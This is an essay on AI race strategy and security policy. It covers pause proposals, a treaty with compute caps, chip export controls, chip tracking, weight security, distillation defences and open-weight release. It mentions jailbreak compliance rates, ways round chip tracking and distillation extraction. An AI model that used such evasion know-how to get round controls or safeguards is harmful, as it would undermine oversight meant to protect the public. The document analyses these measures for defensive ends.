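In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander opposes telling companies and countries to stop unilaterally and raise awareness (SURA). Some supporters of this approach also want safety-minded employees to resign. Alexander would prefer a global pause, but worries about what happens if the campaign for one fails and the most careful people have already left.

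*Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, summarises Alexander's fallback plan:

1. Companies that take the danger seriously build as large a lead as they can.
2. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause among themselves.
3. They use the lead to make one AI system as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before a careless company would catch up.

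On this view, a company that uses its lead to stop now, when models are less dangerous, will have less time to stop later, when safety work would be most useful. Alexander puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 25%, and thinks a really good version of the fallback plan would work more than 90% of the time. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker has sided with him.

The plan requires premise 1 to be true, since a leader would have no reason to hurry if everyone else stopped too. It also requires the lead to last, but American developers have raced since 2023 and Chinese ones have stayed an average of only seven months behind. Racing has also given followers better models to distil, so going faster doesn't necessarily build a larger lead. The leading companies would have only a few months to make a superintelligent system safe, unless they also stopped rivals from copying them.

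Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, told Alexander that it was wild to expect anyone to solve the problem with a lead of six to 12 months. Alexander could reply that AI will do much of the safety research by then, so a month of work near the end may achieve more than a year of it today. But the same AI could also help followers catch up faster. A company would also have to recognise the right moment to stop, which could be hard, judging by Anthropic's difficulty in deciding whether its models had crossed its own thresholds.

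### Objections from Buterin and Mowshowitz

Buterin objects on moral as well as practical grounds. He asks what happens if everyone follows the same rule. If the good side should gain as much power as possible, then everyone who believes they are good should do the same. He thinks Alexander's careful version leads to much the same behaviour as the openly nationalist version, in which America must win. He has only medium confidence in his view, and thinks anyone with more confidence than that about where AI is going is crazy.

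The formal version of his worry is Tan's saviour premium, the extra incentive to race that a developer has when it believes it is safer than a rival. If only one company believed this, and it was right, Alexander's plan could reduce the danger. But a Chinese developer may also believe it is the safer one, and an American sprint for the lead would confirm its fears. However, Buterin's rule doesn't cover what a careful company should do if others refuse to follow it, and someone who gives up a useful weapon because everyone should may still face an opponent who has kept it.

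Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, attacks the idea that careful developers do good by leading, which Amodei calls the Race to the Top. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. This would count against the most pessimistic version of premise 1, in which rivals ignore everything a careful company does.

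Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but replies that Anthropic also leads a race to superintelligence, and that its rivals copy this too. Amodei himself says the method still works, though less strongly, for a company that isn't in first place, so Mowshowitz sees little reason for Anthropic to be at the front. He also worries that job candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead its competitors about what attracts staff.

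Mowshowitz thinks the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to slow Chinese developers. He accepts that others may continue, but denies that they would catch up so soon that the leaders can't risk slowing down. The measured lag supports him on short delays by the whole country.

### Stopping first and checking who follows

Under Geoffrey Irving's proposal, a company that stops training would resume if others didn't join. This is easier to defend than an open-ended halt, because the company can find out whether premise 1 is true without losing much. If the premise is false, the halt spreads.

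The size of that loss depends on who stops. Suppose the leader is L months ahead, the halt lasts T months, and followers move at a fraction f of their usual speed. The leader's remaining lead is L − fT months. The table compares the United States, which leads China by 6.5 months, with a single American company that leads its nearest domestic rival by one month. The one-month figure is an assumption, but it seems reasonable because OpenAI matched the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview within weeks.

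| Length of halt | United States, followers at full speed | United States, followers at half speed | One company, rivals at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.5 months ahead | 5 months ahead | 2 months behind |
| 6 months | 0.5 months ahead | 3.5 months ahead | 5 months behind |
| 12 months | 5.5 months behind | 0.5 months ahead | 11 months behind |

The United States could stop for three months and still be well ahead, even if China kept its full speed. A company acting alone could lose first place in a month, because its American competitors have similar chips and don't depend on copying it. For that company, premise 2 is close to true. It could still sell its existing models and, when it resumed training, use any methods its rivals had published. But it would have to persuade its investors and staff to accept the loss, and Anthropic has answered to public shareholders since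 its record stock market debut on 19 November.

The figures for a single company would matter much less to the fear that rogue states or criminals will get advanced AI. If Anthropic fell two months behind OpenAI, no hostile actor would automatically get a better model. Anthropic would lose influence over the industry, which counts as a harm under premise 4.

A conditional halt also gives rivals a reason to delay joining. If a competitor expects the halt to end after three months, it can claim to be considering the offer, keep training, and narrow the gap before the leader resumes. The halt works best on rivals who want to stop but don't trust others to do the same, because it gives them some assurance. It does little to sway a rival that is determined to win regardless.

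### The AI Futures Project's plan

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, would apply a similar plan to the whole country. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. American negotiators would then push hard for an international agreement. Development would resume only if that failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race regardless. It would go as slowly as possible without losing to China, while the United States looked for ways to slow China down.

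This plan leaves open whether premise 1 is true. A pause and negotiations could test it, and the plan includes steps to take if it proves true. The United States would need to know how fast Chinese developers are moving, because "as slowly as possible without losing" means little if the lead is uncertain by several months. American leaders would also have to restart development in time if talks drag on, and China might prolong the talks in the hope that they won't.

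One advantage of an early pause over Alexander's plan is that followers would have no American model capable of automating AI research to copy. But an early pause uses up time while the danger is smaller, and politicians may find it harder to defend. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a bill that would go further than a training pause. According to Free Beacon, it would outlaw building more AI computing power in the United States and would also ban related exports. The export ban could slow some followers too, but the bill would not stop China from building its own data centres.

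### How much time the small measures buy

Amodei's proposed law would impose a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The aim is to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds its successor and people no longer understand the process. METR has already found that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to UNN.

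The AI Futures Project used its own forecasting model to estimate how much the proposed law and Anthropic's voluntary steps would delay progress:

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same two milestones |
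| Six-week delay to a training run, with other research continuing | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |

A waiting period can have more effect than a longer delay to training. Suppose each new model makes a company's research 20% faster. If the company holds a model back for 75 days, it does 75 days' worth of work in a period when it could have done 90, and it loses another 15 days' worth with each model after that. If it only postpones a training run, its researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime, and the later run benefits. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low.

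The estimates for waiting periods assume that a company applies the wait to every improvement, however small. For the 60 to 90 day period, Lifland also assumes a start in January 2027, and he calls these assumptions generous. The figures are the middle of wide ranges, and they depend on a forecast, which nobody has yet been able to check, of how much AI will speed up research. But they are useful for comparing the measures.

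If all American companies adopted the longest waiting period and China ignored it, the United States would lose about two months of its lead by the time AI could do all AI research, but stay ahead. A company that waited that long alone would fall behind if it were only weeks ahead of its domestic rivals. This may be why Anthropic chose 14 days for itself while recommending 60 to 90 for everyone.

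Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slower development, and that the world is more than a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. If Lifland is right, no country can gain enough time alone, because followers would catch up in a little over two years even at a quarter of their normal speed.

### Who says they would join

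Some AI leaders say they would stop if everybody did. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would join. He answered "I think so", but said the necessary coordination was hard, according to a transcript Shapira gives in *Special Report*. A policy lead at the company later mocked the idea online, and Shapira asks whether Hassabis had been speaking for Google DeepMind.

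Such statements are weak evidence against premise 1, because the speakers don't have to act until everyone else has agreed. In *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes this complaint about Anthropic, which he thinks wants people to discuss an option it is unlikely ever to take. Still, if the leaders mean what they say, they lack assurance that the others would stop too, and an agreement could provide it.

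A private agreement between companies might be illegal. The Tribune notes that American antitrust law may prevent large competitors from jointly restricting production. Governments could remove that obstacle by passing a law or approving the agreement. They would have to be involved anyway in a halt that included China, because an American company has no way of checking what a Chinese one does.

### A treaty with inspectors and penalties

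The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned about superintelligent AI, has published one of the most detailed proposals for a joint halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop the development of more dangerous AI but let people keep using today's safe applications. Lifland mentions it as an example of the kind of deal the AI Futures Project would want.

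MIRI would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations and have inspectors monitor smaller ones down to 10^22. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with almost six times the upper limit, and that xAI trained Grok 4 with 500 times the limit. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to keep them in a declared and monitored facility.

The limit on chips makes the limit on calculations harder to break. At 30% of their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s perform about 10^16 calculations a second, so they would need more than three years to reach 10^24. A cheat would have to hide many more chips. Inspectors would track chips from the factory onwards and check how data centres use them. Governments would also rely on intelligence services and whistleblowers.

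A fixed limit on calculations becomes less effective as methods improve. If the compute needed to reach a given level fell threefold each year, a developer could train a model as good as Kimi K2.5 within the limit after about 19 months. MIRI would therefore also ban research that makes training more efficient or moves AI towards superintelligence. Compliance with that ban would be much harder to verify than a count of chips. A few researchers can work on an idea in an ordinary office, and the Soviet biological weapons programme shows how well a state can disguise banned research as civilian work. But new methods usually need testing on large numbers of chips, which gives inspectors another chance to detect the research.

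Lifland prefers a cap on how much compute companies may use for AI research, which is another restriction that relies on counting. Amodei would rather let governments block a model that reaches a dangerous level without adequate safety measures. His approach is more precise in principle, but it requires regulators to judge how dangerous a model is, which Anthropic found difficult even with its own models. Inspectors from rival countries would probably find it easier to agree on the number of chips in a building.

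### States outside the agreement

MIRI doesn't assume that every country would join. Members would keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment away from countries outside the treaty. If any country, member or not, seemed to be building superintelligence, the others could impose trade restrictions and sanctions, then sabotage its computers and, as a last resort, launch military attacks on its data centres.

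This makes premise 1 less important, because members would try to prevent others from continuing instead of trusting them to stop. It could work against Iran or North Korea, which can't make large numbers of advanced chips themselves. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would at first only give such a state a model it could already have downloaded. But attacking a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a war far worse than the cheating, and the country might not believe the threat of an attack.

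The treaty would also restrict criminals' access to stronger models in a way that a halt by careful companies could not. Its limit would apply to developers who publish weights as well as to those who keep them secret, so the supply of stronger downloadable models would stop or slow greatly.

The greatest danger to the treaty would probably be China or the United States leaving it openly. The Institute for Progress estimates that China has access to computing power equal to 4.6 million H100s. If China expelled the inspectors and used a tenth of that power, it could repeat the training run for Grok 4 in about three weeks, though it would need more time for experiments. The other members would know at once, but they would have little time to respond unless the treaty had required countries to dismantle or disable many of their chips.

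MIRI acknowledges that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement. The hotline between the United States and China falls far short of inspections inside each other's data centres. Rendall and colleagues observe that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. That leaves some room for negotiation, but neither government has publicly offered to stop if the other does.

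## Controls on chips, weights, copying and access

Even without an agreement to halt, the United States and the leading developers can make all five routes to a capable model harder. Most of the controls they added in 2026 target Chinese developers. These would affect criminals only later, if the models they download improved more slowly.

### Build: buying chips and renting them

Since October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. In January 2026 it began to review licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* explains that sellers must list any remote users in China, Iran, North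 Korea, Russia and four other places. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under these licences.

Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. An October 2023 rule barred chip exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China but didn't expressly mention renting out the chips' computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's biggest importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

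The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this trade. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to computing power above a set limit, roughly equal to 750 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS counts data centres that pool their resources as one, so a company can't escape the limit by spreading a training run over several linked sites. Lin reports that some operators that already provide such services must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. Data centres that only run systems for recommending products or content are exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement.

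At 30% of their peak 8-bit speed, 750 H100s could train a model like Kimi K2.5 in about five months, but would need about 35 years to train Grok 4. The rule therefore hinders work at the frontier much more than work well behind it. The limit will also loosen as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given result halves every nine months, as Pilz and colleagues found for image recognition, in two years 750 chips will do what about 4,800 can do today.

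The rule also makes chip sellers check their customers' customers. Sellers must keep records of whether a foreign data centre knows who owns the companies it serves, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a violation. These checks should catch careless front companies, but probably not those whose owners are well hidden.

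The rule's legal basis is uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that its export rules didn't cover providing computing capacity, and it supported a bill that would have given it power over remote access. Congress hasn't passed that bill. BIS now says the 2023 rule always covered these rentals, which would make many past deals illegal. A data centre operator that challenged the rule in court would have a plausible case.

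The rule already seems to be affecting business decisions. The Business Times reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four South-East Asian countries, and that Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Moonshot is looking for compute in Europe, where the same rule applies, and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Smuggling remains a problem. Anthropic cites a case in which American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China.

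Chipmakers bear much of the cost of these controls. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips sold to China and its region in the three months to October 2026, and the Dutch company ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, expects about a fifth of this year's revenue to come from China. The controls may also help foreign competitors. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman regrets voting in 1998 to control satellites as strictly as weapons. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He fears the same will happen with AI chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 of them in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

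His comparison resembles the story of Turkey's drones, but the number of chips is a poor measure of their computing power. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei's chips will provide 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and notes that China was investing heavily in chips before the controls began. Anthropic benefits if its Chinese competitors are short of chips, so it also has a stake in the controls. Kyle Chan expects the controls to widen the gap between Chinese and American models at first, but thinks switching to Chinese chips could make China's developers less vulnerable to such controls over time.

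### Knowing where the chips are

Congressional leaders have agreed to attach three more measures to the annual defence bill, Eastland reported on 4 December:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips.
- The Match Act would press American allies to stop selling China chipmaking equipment, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) explains.
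- The Chip Security Act would require a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad.

None is law yet, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

One way to track a chip is to time its replies. A computer at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a secret code that identifies it. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the computer. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up. The method fails if someone copies the secret code to a machine in the right place.

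*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's CSET, concludes that a chip-tracking system is feasible at a "non-trivial cost" and would give investigators useful leads, but has significant shortcomings that supporters have neglected. The study recommends combining the system with physical inspections and having an independent third party run it.

The chip industry's trade association had called tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Nvidia, a member, privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to install its tracking software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict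 guidelines attached* reports that the software covers just over 100,000 chips so far and that Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse.

The details of the Chip Security Act could weaken it. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the March version allows "periodic" inspections, which smugglers could prepare for, and gives the government up to a year to impose the tracking requirement. Rehman has no legal training, but the point about surprise inspections is sound. Tracking would also do less against North Korea than against China. A state that only wants to run Kimi K3 needs a few dozen chips, and that many missing chips are easy to overlook among millions.

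### Steal: protecting the weights

RAND defines five levels of security for model weights according to the attackers each level should stop:

1. Amateurs
2. Professional hackers looking for easy targets
3. Organised cybercrime groups and insiders
4. Routine operations by the strongest cyber powers
5. Those powers' top-priority operations

Weights protected at level 3 should be safe from a ransomware gang, and level 4 would probably keep out North Korea. RAND considers level 5 impossible for now. A developer can raise its level by keeping fewer copies of the weights, letting fewer employees reach them, and limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. For example, Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so a thief would need 18 days to copy them at one megabyte a second.

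Outsiders can't easily tell which level each leading developer has reached. Anthropic repaired more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, which is a real improvement, but it also means that a developer known for caution had that many weaknesses while training some of the world's best hacking models.

The US government now has less legal control over weights than it planned. In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export control on the weights of advanced closed models (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). The same rule set minimum security obligations for certain approved data centres from January 2026. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule, and in November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security removed both the control on weights and the scheme for approving data centres, according to Holland & Knight's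 *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). An export licence would not have stopped a thief, but the security obligations might have made theft harder. Developers now decide largely for themselves how much to spend on protection and how much inconvenience to impose on researchers who need the weights for experiments.

### Distil: blocking bulk copying

Someone distilling a model learns most from the reasoning it writes out before its answer, so developers concentrate on protecting that reasoning. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic restricts how reasoning can move between accounts, uses a two-stage filter to spot attempts to extract it, and bans or limits persistent offenders. According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, older Claude models, which have weaker protections, can no longer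 read reasoning produced by newer ones, and Anthropic sometimes bans accounts within two hours of the start of a distillation campaign.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives a reduction of 90 to 99% in the reasoning extracted from the company's own models. The figure excludes what distillers take from other companies instead. The difference between 90 and 99% matters because a 90% cut would have left MiniMax with 10 billion of the 100 billion tokens it may have taken from Claude, still more than the 4 billion needed to distil DeepSeek's R1. A 99% cut would have left it with one billion.

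Anthropic has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. Its filter wrongly blocks fewer than one in 1,000 requests, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive, so customers may be charged for legitimate requests that were blocked by mistake.

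The US government is considering penalties for foreign distillation. In April 2026 the White House issued a memorandum on the subject, and a House committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act by 43 votes to 0 (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, 2026; IAPS, *AI Distillation Attacks*, 2026). FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, explains that it would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions and export restrictions against them.

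"Theft" is a doubtful word for distillation, because a distiller usually pays for answers that the company sells to the public, which neither deprives the company of anything nor takes a secret. Developers also use the method, and Anthropic calls it "widely used and legitimate" when a company applies it to its own models. Much of the complaint is that distillers break the terms of service. Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports the bill but objects that its definition relies too heavily on those terms, which companies write themselves. China's embassy called the American measures "unjustified suppression" of Chinese companies, according to SC Media.

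Opening thousands of accounts under false names is deceptive, whatever the copying is called. Extracting reasoning that a developer has hidden is closer to theft than buying ordinary answers is. Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal, which suggests that the law is at best unclear now.

The security argument doesn't depend on who owns a model's answers. Anthropic says that Z.ai extracted hacking ability from leading American models to build GLM-5.3. American government testers judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, able to build complete working attacks. If Anthropic is right about the source, part of an American company's work reached anyone who downloaded the model, within months and without a theft of weights.

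### Download: what to do about open weights

Developers and governments have four main options for open-weight models:

| Option | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | The developer publishes whatever it likes | One release can put a dangerous ability beyond recall |
| Testing first | Testers look for dangerous abilities before the developer publishes | Somebody must decide how much danger is too much |
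| Filtered training data | The developer removes dangerous material before training | General skills can bring much of the ability back |
| Staged release | The developer sells access or helps defenders first, then publishes the weights | Delay helps only if defenders use it |

Testing should include attempts to retrain the model for harmful purposes, because attackers who have the weights can do the same. Filtering worked only partly for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which kept most of its gains in hacking ability.

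Moonshot already uses a short staged release, and scheduled K3's weights for release 11 days after it launched the model as a service. If defenders fix half of their remaining known flaws every three months, they would fix about 8% in 11 days and 75% in six months. But with a six-month delay, the developer would lose much of the attention that an up-to-date open model brings.

The best argument for open-weight models is that they make users less dependent on the companies that develop them. A hospital in Brazil or a ministry in Kenya can run one without sending its records to an American company, and neither the US government nor the developer can cut off its access. Researchers can examine the model directly instead of trusting the developer's account of it. Openness also keeps a few companies from controlling a technology that everyone may come to need. If an equally capable model is already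 available to download, preventing another release denies honest users these benefits while barely hindering criminals.

That last argument works only for models that add nothing new. Since nobody can undo a release, it makes sense to restrict the first release of a model with a dangerous ability, but not the many models that lack it. The threshold would be hard to set for hacking, because defenders want many of the same skills, and easier for biological weapons, because few legitimate users need detailed help with them.

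The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so an American law would not bind their developers. The January 2025 control would not have helped either, because it covered only closed models. The United States could stop American companies from hosting or using a foreign model, but a criminal elsewhere could still download it. The proposed Chinese export ban on AI capable of serious cyberattacks may therefore limit what criminals can download more than any law Congress passes.

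### Use a service: checking customers and watching for abuse

Developers that sell access vary widely in how well they block harmful requests. Anthropic reports that when American government testers used a common method of tricking models, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models they tested. Most attackers can reword a failed request and try again, though, so a low compliance rate mostly slows them rather than stopping them.

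Filters also block many honest requests when attacks are rare. If one request in 100,000 comes from an attacker and a filter wrongly blocks one in 1,000 of the rest, it will block about 100 honest requests for each one from an attacker. A company can accept that if it sends the blocked users to a weaker model, but a doctor or security researcher whose work often resembles an attack will be blocked repeatedly.

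Identity checks let a company give a verified hospital or security firm more freedom than an anonymous customer. But they don't detect stolen login keys, and they cover only the immediate customer. Anthropic found that questions typed into Moonshot's Kimi had been passed on to Claude, so the people asking them didn't need Anthropic accounts. One of the questions, linked to the Chinese army, was about analysing surveillance footage.

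A developer can give only a short list of trusted organisations access to its AI's most dangerous abilities. When Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Such limits are largely voluntary, so a company can drop them when a competitor releases a similar model to everyone. They also give the company a great deal of power, because the organisations it doesn't choose have to defend themselves with weaker tools.

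### One attempt to combine the controls

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, put most of these controls into one plan to keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorists and small pariah states. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt formerly ran Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They borrow from the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons:

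- Compute security means knowing where advanced chips are and preventing smuggling, much as governments keep track of uranium.
- Information security means protecting the weights of the most advanced models.
- AI security means that companies detect and block misuse, as firms that make DNA to order screen for known pathogens.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to restrain one another by threatening sabotage, from secret interference with training runs to attacks on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They don't expect voluntary pauses to end the race between great powers.

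The plan is weakest against terrorists. Chip tracking can slow a pariah state that wants to build its own model, but it won't stop a group that downloads an existing model and runs it on a few rented servers. Protecting one developer's weights doesn't help either if another developer publishes an equally good model. Pilz and colleagues expect controls on the largest developers to contain the worst risks only "for a time", because training keeps getting cheaper, and they want governments to use that time to build defences.

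Powers that threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects must be able to see into them to know when to act, but strong information security is meant to keep spies out. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that developers need only enough security to stop rogue actors, but security that keeps out North Korea's skilled hackers would also make spying harder for China. If a power can't tell how far along its rival is, it may attack too early or not at all.

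### Controls with and without a halt

Protecting model weights and monitoring for misuse are necessary whether or not the leading developers stop. If they continue, each new model is more valuable to a thief, and if they stop, a stolen copy keeps its value longer because their last models stay near the frontier for longer. Defenders need access to strong models in either case. None of these measures requires China's consent, and China has its own reasons to want dangerous AI kept from criminals and terrorists.

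Controls on chips and distillation matter more during a halt by the leading American developers, because how long they can halt depends on how fast their followers advance. The leading companies might also rent out chips they no longer needed for training. The November rule covers only data centres outside the United States, so the US government would have to make sure that Chinese developers didn't rent the idle chips inside the country.

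The same controls are also the most likely to obstruct an agreement with China. Amodei wants to seek coordination with Beijing while "holding the line on export controls", and Anthropic argues that a large American lead would make China more willing to negotiate. That might be true for a rule about testing or reporting accidents. A joint halt would be harder for China to accept, because it would have to stop while it was behind and still cut off from the chips it would need to catch up if the deal collapsed. Chinese leaders could reasonably suspect that the halt was another way of keeping China behind.

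The United States could instead offer to relax some chip controls in return for a halt that inspectors could check. A legal ban on chip exports, such as the 18-month one in the AI Overwatch Act, would make it harder for a president to deliver on that offer. If Washington tracks chips to enforce its own export rules, Beijing will probably treat the tracking as spying, but inspectors from both countries could use the same technology to check a joint halt. They would need to track Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's. The more export controls push Chinese developers towards Huawei, the more chips will be beyond the reach of any tracking system the United States can set up alone.
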